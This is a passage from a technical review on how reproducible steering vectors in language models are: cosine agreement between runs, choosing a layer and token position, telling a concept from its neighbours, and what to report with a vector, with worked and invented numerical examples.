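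Vector length probably explains part of the correlation with effect size. Braun added the raw mean difference without rescaling it. Single-pair differences were, if anything, longer in the more steerable datasets, so the least steerable datasets were steered with vectors less than half as long. A shorter vector would have had a smaller effect even if its direction were equally good. Length can't easily explain why some questions moved the wrong way, because a modest change in a vector's length changes the size of its effect but not the sign. The correlation with movement in the wrong direction is therefore better evidence that the vector's direction fits some behaviours poorly.

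The thesis also reports that two trained classifiers separate the two kinds of answer almost completely, even in datasets where steering works badly. This doesn't show that the model represents those behaviours clearly, because Braun measured the separation on the same 1,000 activations used to train the classifiers. A classifier can nearly always separate 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions perfectly, even if the labels are random.

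### Different prompts, different vectors, similar averages

Braun and colleagues also tested whether better extraction prompts would make steering more reliable. They used seven prompt types, which varied in whether the prompt already contained the answer letter, whether it opened with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and whether it included five worked examples. They tested all the vectors on the same plain questions.

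Steering vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86 when they came from different prompt types. Within one prompt type, vectors computed from 200 to 500 pairs had similarities above 0.99, though shared pairs may have raised these values. Changing the prompt type therefore changed the direction far more than drawing a new sample did.

Average results were similar across prompt types. Every type moved the average answer in the intended direction, and none was clearly best. With each type, the answers to 29 to 43% of questions moved the wrong way. The effects of many prompt types correlated above 0.8 with each other across datasets, so a behaviour that was hard to steer with one type was usually hard to steer with the others.

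The correlations were much weaker for individual questions, and the vectors from prompts with five worked examples correlated negatively with many of the others. Vectors with similar average effects therefore helped and harmed different questions, so swapping one for another may cause failures on inputs that used to work.

The prompt types also show a limit of the first predictor, because vectors from instruction prompts agreed more closely than those from standard prompts but steered no better. When the prompts had an instruction and no answer letter, vectors from only 10 pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the 500-pair reference in most datasets. After correcting for the shared pairs, this implies an agreement of about 0.90 between separate sets of 10. For the standard prompts, the κ values in the table imply an agreement of 0.77 for the most steerable datasets and less than 0.40 for the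 least steerable.

A likely reason is that the same two instructions occur in every pair. They add nearly the same difference each time, which makes the single pairs resemble one another whether or not the model represents the behaviour well. The similarity of single pairs can therefore help to predict which behaviours will steer well under a fixed prompt format, but it is a poor way to choose the format. (The test questions resembled the standard extraction prompts, which may have put the other types at a disadvantage.)

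Braun concludes that unreliable steering comes mainly from how the model represents a behaviour and that better training data can't fix it. The experiments support only the narrower claim that these seven prompt types didn't fix it at one layer of one model. Braun also acknowledges that the predictors in the thesis are correlations and don't establish a cause.

### One vector, many inputs

Steering can have different effects on different questions even when runs agree perfectly. Every question receives the same vector, so the differences must come from how the model responds to it on each input.

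Tan and colleagues had earlier traced part of the variation to the answer format. Although they randomised the answer letters in the training pairs, steering worked better when the desired answer had a particular letter. The model was easier to steer when that letter was B for a dataset about accepting changes to its goals, and when it was A for one about awareness of being a language model. Datasets with yes-or-no answers showed a similar bias, more often towards "Yes". These biases explained much of the variation between inputs in some datasets, but most of it remained unexplained in others.

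Balancing the training data doesn't remove this bias. New balanced samples would reproduce the same vector, so agreement between runs would stay high. The bias shows up only when the test results are split by answer letter.

The average effect can also differ from the effect on almost every input. In several datasets where steering worked poorly, Tan and colleagues found two clusters of inputs, sometimes with one moving in the right direction and the other in the wrong direction. If half of the inputs have an effect of +3 and half have −1, the average is +1, although no input changes by that amount.

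Steering also became less effective, on average, when the researchers added prompt instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly with and without these instructions. This is a practical problem because people often use steering to get behaviour that the model doesn't already show.

### A reproducible vector can still depend on its source

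Scherbakov and colleagues extracted vectors separately from the stories written by each of two models. The median cosine between the two sets of vectors was about 0.87, an angle of about 30 degrees, yet vectors from one model's stories classified the other model's stories with a median AUROC of 0.993 to 0.998. With equal numbers of training stories, using vectors from the same model's stories raised the AUROC by at most 0.002.

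Classification hardly suffers because most of the separation between the two sides remains (87% here), as with the 8-story vectors. Steering adds the whole vector to the activations, including a component at right angles to the other writer's vector that is half as long as the full vector (sin 30° = 0.5). Scherbakov and colleagues don't compare the effects of steering with each writer's vector, so their results don't show whether this component changes the output.

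Splitting one mixed collection can't reveal this dependence. Suppose each writer's vector is a shared part of length 1 plus a part of length 0.39 peculiar to that writer, with all these parts at right angles:

- Writer A: (1, 0.39, 0, 0)
- Writer B: (1, 0, 0.39, 0)
- A new writer, C: (1, 0, 0, 0.39)

The cosine between A's and B's vectors is 1/(1 + 0.39²) = 0.87, which matches the data. Two random halves of the mixed stories both give (1, 0.195, 0.195, 0), so their cosine is 1. But a vector from writer C's stories has a cosine of only 0.90 with the mixed vector, and more stories from A and B would not raise this. The 0.90 is only a rough guess at what a third writer would give, because there are only two real writers to compare.

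Scherbakov and colleagues measured how sensitive each concept is to the prompt format by scoring how well its vectors agreed across three chat formats. Depending on the model, the score was 0.967 to 0.982 for comforting against tormenting, but only 0.894 to 0.932 for working backward from a goal. The concepts whose vectors changed most with the format were largely the same in all three models, with a rank correlation of 0.83.

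Changing the format also shifts many vectors along the same few directions. Ten directions accounted for 71 to 75% of the total squared change across all concepts, compared with less than 1% if the changes had been random. This suggests that part of each vector represents the style of the surrounding text. A researcher could estimate this part from many concepts and remove it, but that would probably damage vectors for concepts that are about style, such as verbosity.

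Language is another such source. The difference between the two sides of a contrast points in a slightly different direction in Mandarin stories than in the other four languages. The offset is only about 9 to 12% of the vector's length, but it is consistent enough to tell Mandarin pairs from the rest with a median AUROC of 0.942 in Qwen. Because every random half of the collection contains the same share of Mandarin, this offset doesn't lower the agreement between halves either.

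### Predicting the best layer for steering

Scherbakov and colleagues also tried to explain why middle layers steer well. A concept vector at any layer is the difference between the two sides at the embedding plus the differences that each attention layer and MLP has added. The researchers used these contributions to predict the best layer without any steering:

1. For 259 concepts, they ran 8 English stories per side through the model and computed the mean difference between the sides in every attention and MLP output.
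2. They measured how far each MLP's contribution points along the concept's vector at the end of the model. They divided its dot product with that final vector by the vector's squared length and took the median over concepts, m. A value of −0.1 means that the MLP removes a tenth of the final vector's length.
3. They estimated how much each MLP shrinks or amplifies a push already in the residual stream. This is g, which is m divided by the total that earlier attention layers and MLPs have added along the final vector, with a small minimum to avoid dividing by nearly zero.
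4. For each layer r, they added up the positive MLP contributions still to come, after adjusting each for what happens to the push on the way:

E(r) = Σ max(m_b, 0) · Π (1 + g_b′), summing over blocks b from r onward and multiplying over blocks b′ from r up to the one before b

In an invented example with three blocks, m is −0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and g is −0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. A push added before block 1 loses half its strength there, so E(1) = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.28. A push added before block 2 avoids this loss, so E(2) = 0.2 + 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.56. Before block 3, only one positive contribution remains, so E(3) = 0.3. The best place to add the push is just after the MLPs stop weakening the concept and before they finish strengthening it.

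In all three models, the MLP contributions are negative in a run of blocks before the middle and turn positive about halfway through. The researchers compared E with how strongly a language-model judge found the concept expressed in steered text:

| Model | Layers | Layers tested | MLP contribution turns positive | Predicted best | Judged best | Layers with at least 90% of the best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
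| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 12–24 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 16–24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 11–21 | 15 | 15 | 14 | 13–18 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 14–28 | 23 | 23 | 22 | 20–27 |

Coming within one layer each time is limited evidence for E, because the researchers tested only about the middle third of each model. Always guessing the middle of the tested range would have given layers 18, 16 and 21, which are off by one, two and one layers. The better evidence is that E follows the whole curve of judged scores, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.96, even though the researchers didn't fit it to those scores. Versions of the formula that left out either the change to the push or the later contributions did not match all three curves.

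This is a plausible account of where steering works, but it doesn't explain where directions are reproducible. E depends only on mean differences, while agreement also depends on how much individual pairs vary around the mean. With enough stories, doubling that variation would leave E unchanged and double κ. The prediction didn't require very reproducible vectors. Based on the median κ for matched stories, two vectors from 8 pairs each should have an agreement of only about 0.74, and taking the median over 259 concepts probably removed much of the noise.

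### The best steering layer and the most reproducible one

No published data allow a direct comparison of steering effect and agreement across all the layers of one model. Scherbakov and colleagues measured agreement only at the layer where vectors classified best in each of three models (layers 22, 14 and 22). Steering worked best at layers 19, 14 and 22. The best layer for classification was therefore also the best for steering in Llama and Gemma, but this doesn't show that those layers are the most reproducible.

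Agreement between runs may stay high at depths where steering has begun to decline. Tan and colleagues tried every layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat and chose layer 13 of 32 (41% of the depth), which was close to the best for many of their datasets. In Varshney's refusal data, agreement was lowest at 43% of the depth and stayed high from 57% to 86%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the judged steering score had fallen below 90% of its maximum by layer 19 (59% of the depth). This evidence is weak because the results come from different models and concepts.

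Good classification at a layer doesn't mean that layer is the best one for steering either. In Qwen3-8B, 128 tokens were enough for good classification at every layer after the embedding, but steering at layers 12 to 15 scored less than 90% as high as steering at layer 19.

### Choosing a layer

Since agreement doesn't measure the effect on behaviour, its best use is to exclude layers where the direction depends too much on the sample. Steering tests can then decide among the rest. Suppose that a user requires an agreement of 0.90 and gets these (invented) results on held-out prompts:

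| Layer | c | Mean effect | Inputs moved the wrong way | Fluency, 0–2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.71 | 1.6 | 24% | 1.5 |
| 12 | 0.93 | 1.9 | 18% | 1.6 |
| 16 | 0.97 | 1.8 | 12% | 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 1.1 | 27% | 1.8 |

Layer 8 is unsuitable because another sample could give a noticeably different vector. Layer 20 has the highest agreement but the weakest effect. Layer 12 has a slightly larger effect than layer 16, but layer 16 is the better choice because it moves fewer inputs the wrong way and produces more fluent text. The difference in agreement between 0.93 and 0.97 does not affect this choice.

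Excluding a few layers will often weaken steering only a little, because steering tends to work almost equally well over a range of layers. In Qwen, nine of the 13 tested layers reached at least 90% of the best judged score.

The comparison should include several steering strengths at each layer, since a layer can look poor only because the steering was too weak or too strong. Scherbakov and colleagues found that stronger steering made the concept more visible but the text less fluent and less relevant to the prompt. They rated each of these three qualities from 0 to 2 and combined the ratings with a harmonic mean, which is zero if any rating is zero, so a response that expresses the concept in gibberish scores zero. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5.

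The two signs of a vector also need separate tests. At the highest strength and the best layer for Qwen, 47% of responses steered towards the opposite side of a contrast were highly repetitive, compared with 17% of those steered towards the concept. Reversing a vector doesn't change its agreement between runs, so c can't be used to detect this difference.

The final test should use different prompts from those used to choose the layer and strength, because the best of many settings looks better than it is on the prompts used to choose it. Tan and colleagues divided each dataset into 40% for extracting the vector, 10% for choosing the settings and 50% for the final test. Steering moves many inputs the wrong way in some datasets, so the final results should include the share of these inputs alongside the average effect.

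For optimised vectors, low agreement between seeds is a weaker reason to exclude a layer, because vectors that disagree can steer equally well. It makes more sense to test each vector's steering effect and keep the layer if nearly all of them pass.

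## How much agreement to require before using a vector

The requirement of 0.90 in the last example was arbitrary. A better one depends on how much noise a vector contains and how much harm that noise does in a particular use. If two independent vectors have a cosine of c with each other, about 1 − c of each one's squared length is noise, and each has a cosine of about √c with the true mean direction. A vector of length 1 therefore has a part of length about √c along the true direction and a part of length about √(1 − c) at right angles to it.

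| c | On-target part | Off-target part | Angle from the true mean direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 45° |
| 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 33° |
| 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 27° |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 18° |
| 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.22 | 13° |
| 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.10 | 6° |

Steering with a vector and claiming that it represents a specific concept require different cutoffs. At c = 0.8, the on-target part is still 0.89 of the dose, so steering may lose little. But the off-target part is 0.45 of the dose, which is large enough to ruin a claim about exactly which concept the vector represents.

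### Ranking texts

Ranking tolerates the most noise. If activations varied equally in every direction, noise would reduce d′, the separation between the two sides, to √c times its noise-free value, where c is the agreement between runs. A direction with a noise-free AUROC of 0.99 would then still reach 0.95 at an agreement of 0.5.

In practice, d′ falls by more than predicted. In the three models of Scherbakov and colleagues, agreement was about 0.92 with 128 stories per side and 0.43 with 8, so d′ with 8 stories should have been about 68% of its value with 128. The published AUROCs imply that it was between 40% and 54%, if the models ranked in the same order at both sample sizes. A likely reason is that the noise in a vector lies mostly along directions in which stories vary a lot, so it spreads out the scores on each side as well as bringing the means closer together.

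It is therefore better to measure classification accuracy on unseen texts than to infer it from c. A classifier can also succeed where directions hardly agree. Said and colleagues found an agreement of 0.101 for Yoruba in Gemma 4 E2B, at a layer where a separately trained classifier was right 62.5% of the time.

Agreement between vectors matters more when decisions depend on the scores of individual texts. Suppose a monitor sends the highest-scoring 1% of chats to a human reviewer. If activations varied equally in every direction, scores from two vectors with a cosine of 0.43 would correlate at only 0.43 among texts on the same side. Monitors using these two vectors could have the same AUROC and still flag largely different chats. Someone who needs stable flags should score the same ordinary texts with two independent vectors and compare which texts each one flags.

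### Steering

For steering, a simple requirement comes from the share of the dose that the user is willing to lose:

c ≥ (1 − loss)²

Keeping the loss to 10% requires an agreement of 0.81, and keeping it to 5% requires 0.90. The user can also make up the loss by raising the steering strength. At c = 0.8, multiplying the strength by 1/0.89 = 1.12 restores the full on-target dose, but the off-target part grows by the same factor.

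Whether the off-target part does any harm has to be tested. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* added four random vectors to its speech model, each as long as the emotion vectors. An emotion classifier gave unsteered speech a 0.60 probability of being neutral. That probability was 0.53 to 0.60 with the random vectors and 0.01 to 0.13 with the emotion vectors. The random vectors also had little effect on how intelligible the speech was. A random vector less than half as long would presumably have even less effect.

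Extraction noise isn't random in this sense, however, because it is larger in the directions in which the texts differ, and those may affect the output more than random directions do. To test this, a researcher can subtract one run's vector from another's, which mostly cancels the concept and leaves noise spread over the same directions as the noise in each vector. The researcher can then rescale this difference to √(1 − c) of the intended dose and add it to the model's activations. If the output hardly changes, the noise is probably harmless for steering at this dose.

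### Telling a concept from its neighbour

A claim that a vector represents warmth, and not something close to it such as empathy, needs much higher agreement. Scherbakov and colleagues tested this for all 1,036 of their concepts. They split each concept's stories into halves of 500 per side, measured how well the two vectors agreed, and corrected that figure to the full set of stories. They then found the nearest other concept, taking the cosine across halves so that shared sampling noise couldn't make two concepts look alike. With q for the cosine between the two concepts and c for the corrected agreement, the test is

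ratio = √(1 − q²) / √(1 − c²)

The ratio divides the separation between the concepts by the noise, both expressed as sines of angles. It was above 2.4 for every concept in all three models.

In Qwen3-8B, the vectors for warmth and empathy have a cosine of 0.943, so their separation is 0.333. If two equally noisy warmth vectors from different runs have a cosine of 0.90, the noise is 0.436 and the ratio of separation to noise is only 0.76. Either warmth vector would then have an expected cosine of 0.95 × 0.943 = 0.89 with a precisely measured empathy vector, almost the same as its 0.90 with the other warmth vector, so cosine alone can't distinguish it from an empathy vector.

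Keeping the noise to half the separation, a ratio of 2, requires

c ≥ √(1 − (1 − q²)/4)

This is 0.986 for warmth and empathy. The table applies the formula to other concepts near warmth. The last column assumes matched stories and the median noise ratio of about 2.8, though warmth's κ may differ.

| Concept to tell apart from warmth | Cosine with warmth | Agreement needed | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
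| Empathy | 0.943 | 0.986 | 198 |
| Emotional availability | 0.887 | 0.973 | 101 |
| Care | 0.850 | 0.965 | 77 |
| A typical concept | 0.163 | 0.870 | 19 |

The ratio of 2 is itself a fairly strict convention. If agreement were 0.90 for both concepts, the average cosine would be 0.90 between two warmth vectors and 0.85 between a warmth vector and an empathy vector. Enough independent runs could show that this gap is real, and therefore that the concepts differ. But any single warmth vector would still be about as far from the true warmth direction as the true empathy direction is.

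The test also depends on which other concepts the researcher includes. If the collection had left out empathy, the same warmth vector would have looked clearly distinct.

*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* comes closest to testing the neighbour check against steering results. In its comparison of directions from separate halves of the speakers, sadness agreed with itself much better than with any other emotion, by a margin of 0.58 in cosine. For anger, happiness and surprise, the margins were only 0.01 to 0.05. The vectors then steered the model while it spoke 720 fixed sentences:

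| Emotion requested | Its score after steering | Strongest other emotion | Score of real speech for that emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 0.650 | Happiness, 0.037 | 0.448 |
| Happiness | 0.481 | Surprise, 0.276 | 0.633 |
| Anger | 0.177 | Happiness, 0.328 | 0.717 |
| Surprise | 0.136 | Happiness, 0.463 | 0.458 |

The check correctly singled out sadness and rightly warned about anger and surprise. Happiness was an exception, because it mostly reached its own target despite a margin of about 0.01. These results are encouraging for the check, but four emotions in one model are far too few to set a cutoff.

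Removing half of the direction that the emotions share helped in one case, raising the anger score from 0.184 to 0.288 and lowering the competing happiness score from 0.334 to 0.162. Removing all of it reduced the anger score to 0.016, and for surprise, removing even half was harmful. The shared direction evidently contained some of what made the vectors work.

### Tracking a direction across model versions

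Detecting whether a model update has changed a direction requires high agreement, because the old and new directions are close together. Suppose an update turns a direction by 18 degrees, which gives a true cosine of 0.95. If agreement is 0.80 in both versions, the expected cosine between vectors from the two versions is 0.80 without the turn and 0.76 with it. In the earlier worked example, four runs at a similar agreement left a margin of 0.10 on either side, so a change of 0.04 would go unnoticed. To keep the angle between runs on the same version to 9 degrees, half the size of the turn, agreement must be about 0.988 in each version.

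Lower agreement may be enough if the researcher corrects the cosine for the noise in each version, as in the comparison of two fine-tuned copies, and the interval around the corrected cosine is narrow enough to exclude 1. Said and colleagues warn that the value expected from noise alone is not a strict upper limit and does not test whether two directions are equivalent. A corrected cosine of 1 with an interval from 0.7 to 1.3 is therefore poor evidence that nothing has changed.

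These figures apply only if the new version was trained starting from the old weights, because a model trained from scratch would first need a map between its activations and the old model's.

### Where 0.7, 0.9 and 0.95 come from

The cutoffs in common use are conventions, and how strict each one is depends on the design of the experiment. Researchers use 0.7 for matching features between sparse autoencoders, and 0.9 and 0.95 as round numbers on convergence plots. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* uses 0.8, which counts its direction for sanctity as stable at 13 of 16 layers and its direction for care at 10. Because its bootstrap samples overlap, 0.8 corresponds to an agreement of only about 0.44.

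No published study seems to have fixed a cutoff on agreement in advance and then shown that vectors above it work better than vectors below it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* shows that vectors converge faster for behaviours that steer well, but this is a trend across 36 datasets, and the paper doesn't test a cutoff. Consistent single-pair differences could also cause both the fast convergence and the good steering. In that case, collecting more pairs would raise agreement without making the behaviour easier to steer.

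A proper validation would extract vectors for many concepts from samples of different sizes and measure how well each vector steers at the same dose. Comparing small and large samples within each concept would show how much noise weakens steering, separately from how steerable the concept is. Scherbakov and colleagues' public stories would be a good starting point, since their vectors already steer 1,035 concepts.

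### A decision between three layers

Suppose a researcher wants a vector for one concept and has 400 pairs, split into four disjoint sets of 100. The numbers in the first row and the last five rows of this table are invented, except for the ratio of separation to noise, which is calculated from the others.

| | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| c with 100 pairs per run | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
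| Implied κ | 39 | 7.5 | 18 |
| Pairs needed for c = 0.95 | 739 | 143 | 335 |
| Expected c with all 400 pairs | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 95th percentile of c with shuffled labels | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Cosine with the nearest other concept | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Separation ÷ noise, using all 400 pairs | 1.7 | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| Mean steering effect on held-out prompts | 0.9 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Inputs moved the wrong way | 27% | 13% | 12% |

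None of the three layers reaches 0.95 with 100 pairs, but pooling the four sets should bring the middle and late layers above 0.95 without any new texts. The early layer would need 339 more pairs, and there is little reason to collect them because vectors at that layer steer weakly.

All three agreements are well above the null baseline, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The neighbour check is more informative. Its cosines with the nearest concept should come from separate texts and be corrected for noise. At the late layer, the ratio is only 1.2 because another concept is very close to the vector, even though the expected agreement between runs is 0.96. Raising the ratio to 2 would take about 1,190 pairs.

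The middle layer is the better choice for studying how the model represents this concept. For changing the model's behaviour, the late layer is slightly better on these figures, and its vector may be usable even if it is unclear which concept it represents. In that case, the held-out test should also score the neighbouring concept, because a vector meant to add warmth could have a large effect and still make the answers more empathetic than warm.

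### Why agreement may be low

More pairs are the obvious response to low agreement, but they help only with some of its causes.

| Cause | Typical sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Too few pairs | Cosines are low but mostly positive, and rise as predicted when n doubles | Add pairs on new topics |
| Mixed meanings | Runs agree within a subtopic but not between subtopics | Narrow the contrast, or fix the share of each subtopic |
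| Mislabelled examples | Agreement rises after someone checks the labels | Relabel or filter |
| Wrong token positions | Agreement or steering changes sharply with the position | Compare positions on separate data |
| Arbitrary sign | Cosines are large, but some are negative | Set each sign from that run's own examples |
| Several valid solutions | Optimised vectors disagree but steer equally well | Test each vector's effect, and the midpoint of two |

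Mixing several concepts in one contrast can lower agreement between runs even without other noise. Suppose a contrast for harmful requests covers hacking and explosives, and their two directions are perpendicular and equally long. If 70% of the harmful requests in one run and 30% in another are about hacking, with the rest about explosives, the two runs' vectors would have a cosine of 0.72. Drawing both runs at random from one large collection would hide this problem, because each would have nearly the same mixture.

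*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) shows that such mixtures occur in practice. Its method splits a difference-in-means vector into several basis vectors. On a safety dataset, these included separate vectors for hacking, explosives, trafficking, misinformation and rejection. Another seed produced the same broad families, but the number of vectors and how finely they divided the concepts changed. It may therefore be easier to tell that a vector is mixed than to find a unique way to split it.

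Wrong labels are surprisingly expensive. If a fraction f of the pairs have their two sides swapped, the mean difference shrinks to 1 − 2f of its length, and the noise ratio becomes

κ′ = (1 + κ)/(1 − 2f)² − 1

If κ = 10 and a fifth of the pairs are swapped, κ′ is about 30, so reaching an agreement of 0.95 takes about 560 pairs instead of 190. Checking the labels of 190 pairs is probably less work than writing 370 new ones.

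Runs may disagree because several different vectors work equally well, which is mainly a concern for optimised vectors. A researcher should accept this explanation only if each vector clearly changes the behaviour. Otherwise the vectors may seem equivalent only because none of them has much effect, as may have happened with Venkatesh and Kurapath's sentiment vectors.

### A flat response in Mistral-7B

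*Same recipe, different curves*, a blog post by bamdad, shows how hard these causes can be to separate. Bamdad steered three models toward and away from formality at increasing strengths and measured the effect. In Qwen2.5-7B, the effect rose, peaked and then reversed as the text broke down. In Llama-3.1-8B, it kept rising until the text became incoherent. In Mistral-7B, it was almost flat in both directions, which made the model look hard to steer on formality.

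To check the formality vector, bamdad extracted it again from random subsamples containing 70% of the 69 contrast pairs. The cosines were −0.81, −0.29 and 0.69. On the same model, a sentiment vector had a cosine of 0.95 between subsamples and steered well, and a verbosity vector had a cosine of 0.93. bamdad concludes that the formality vector was noise and that its flat response is not evidence about Mistral.

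The check was worthwhile because an ineffective vector and an unresponsive model produce the same flat curve. If the vector is reproducible, a flat curve is some evidence that the model is unresponsive, though the vector could still represent the wrong thing. A problem with the extraction is the first explanation to consider when the vector is not reproducible. The conclusion that this vector was pure noise is less certain, for several reasons.

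Three re-extractions give only three cosines. The vectors came from repeng, a library that takes the first principal component of the differences, and the sign of that component is arbitrary unless something sets it. If the three cosines compare the same three vectors, reversing one vector would make them 0.81, 0.29 and 0.69, with a mean of 0.60. That is close to the 0.55 to 0.64 that bamdad found for formality in the other two models with the same share of the pairs. Sign flips could make all three cosines positive half the time even for unrelated vectors, so this is only weak evidence for a shared axis. Still, sign flips could explain much of the apparent difference between Mistral and the other models. bamdad doesn't report whether each run's own examples set the sign of its vector.

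The subsamples also overlap, so differences in means from two random 70% subsets would have a cosine of about 0.70 even if the data contained no concept. The baseline may be different for principal components, and measuring it would require shuffled labels. The same problem affects the vectors that bamdad considers sound. With 90% of the pairs, the formality cosines were 0.97 in Qwen and 0.83 in Llama, but averaged vectors would have a cosine of 0.90 from noise alone.

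The software may have added some disagreement too. In a separate post, *Two bugs in repeng*, bamdad reports that the library computed principal components with a randomised method and no fixed seed, so identical inputs gave vectors with cosines of only 0.52 to 0.90 for weak or abstract concepts. Another fault appeared when every pair had the same positive prompt. Subtracting the mean then removed the concept, and the first component described only how the negative prompts differed. Agreement between halves of the data was about 0.1 to 0.4, compared with 0.98 for a difference in means. It isn't clear that either fault affected the Mistral vector, but both are reasons to try another extraction method before blaming the data.

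bamdad also points out that a strong push along the Mistral vector hardly affected general ability, while the same relative dose reduced Qwen's scores on two benchmarks to zero. An inert vector would explain this, but so would a model that tolerates large pushes. The most useful next test would be to divide the 69 pairs into disjoint halves and compute a difference in means from each. If the halves agree and the pooled vector steers, PCA was the problem. If they agree but the vector still has no effect, the original explanation, that Mistral resists formality steering, becomes more plausible again.

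### Keeping only examples whose behaviour recurs

Some behaviours appear spontaneously, so researchers have to find examples in the model's own output. In *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026) studied reflection, where a reasoning model pauses to check its work or change its approach. An earlier method, SEAL, finds these moments by searching for words such as "wait" or "verify". But a model may write "wait" without reconsidering anything, so many of SEAL's positive examples may not contain reflection.

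The filter cuts the text off just before each detected moment, has the model continue from there ten times, and counts how often reflection recurs. It keeps the moments where reflection recurs at least eight times. Of 541 moments, 93.3% failed, and the average recurrence rate was 0.167. Ten continuations are a rough test, since a moment with a true recurrence rate of 0.6 would still pass about one time in six.

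The researchers extracted vectors from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and steered it away from reflection on 500 mathematics problems. Accuracy was 60.8% without steering, 73.4% with SEAL's vector and 78.4% with their own, from which they had also removed directions related to the question's content. In a comparison of the two changes, filtering alone added 7.0 points over SEAL and removing content alone added 1.6.

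The effect on agreement between runs is less certain, because Zhuang and colleagues measured accuracy. In their model of the data, the average signal is proportional to the recurrence rate. Raising the rate from 0.167 to 0.8 would make the mean difference 4.8 times as long, which would reduce κ by a factor of about 23. But the filter leaves only about 36 of the 541 moments, a fifteenth as many. Agreement depends on κ/n, which would therefore fall by a factor of only about 1.5. A researcher who filters this strictly should collect more text to start with.

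The threshold of 0.8 has some support from outcomes, because it was chosen by comparing accuracies in tests with shorter answers. But it applies to how often a behaviour recurs, so it is not a reason to require a cosine similarity of 0.8.

### Choosing better token positions

*Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) shows how much the token position can matter. The researchers extracted vectors for 512 concepts from Llama-3.1-8B, using prompts with and without a prefix that evokes the concept, such as an instruction to speak as someone afraid of marriage. Every prompt ended with the same four tokens, which introduce the assistant's answer. The table shows the share of concepts that steered successfully with vectors from three of these positions and from the researchers' own selection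 method.

| Concepts | Marker that opens the header | The word "assistant" | Marker that closes the header | Attention-guided selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 74.5% | 9.3% | 10.3% | 72.7% |
| Moods | 72.5% | 78.8% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Experts | 36.3% | 13.5% | 54.7% | 78.6% |
| Average over all five classes | 61.3% | 26.6% | 49.3% | 78.2% |

No fixed token position was best for every class. The attention-guided method instead chooses, at each layer, the token with the highest attention to the prefix, on the assumption that this token contains the most information about the concept. This raised the average success rate from 49.3%, with the position used in earlier work, to 78.2%. The best fixed position reached 61.3%, so comparing fixed positions would have achieved about 40% of this gain.

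These results are about steering, and agreement between runs might not have revealed the problem. Every positive prompt contains the same prefix, which could raise agreement without improving steering, as the fixed instructions did in Braun and colleagues' prompts. If agreement is high but steering fails, the token position is still worth checking.

Choosing the position separately in every run could also lower agreement, because two runs might select different tokens at the same layer. A researcher should choose the positions once on separate data and keep them fixed. They can repeat the selection in a second analysis to measure how much the choice itself varies.

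### What to report with a vector

A cosine alone gives the next user very little to go on. Said and colleagues ask researchers to report how they divided the topics, how they selected the layer and what limit they placed on overlap with text length. The middle-layer vector from the decision example might come with the following record, in which the additional figures are also invented:

- **Kind of run:** Four re-extractions from the same frozen model, with no text or topic shared between sets. Each vector is a difference in means at the last token.
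- **Number of examples:** 100 pairs per run on 25 topics, and 400 pairs in the final vector.
- **Layer profile:** Agreement at every layer, counting the first block as layer 1, with the selected layer marked and the rule for selecting it.
- **Agreement and interval:** 0.93 with 100 pairs per run, with a jackknife interval from 0.88 to 0.98. The expected value for the final vector is 0.98.
- **Null baseline:** A 95th percentile of 0.10 from 1,000 label shuffles at this layer.
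- **Nearest neighbour:** A cosine of 0.80 with the closest of 50 other concepts, and a ratio of separation to noise of 3.1. The record should name the closest concept and list the others.
- **Steering effect:** A mean effect of 1.7 on 500 held-out prompts, with 13% moved the wrong way. Random vectors of the same length had an effect of 0.1. The record should also give the strength and the fluency score, because in bamdad's tests the largest apparent formality effect in Mistral came from repetitive, broken text.
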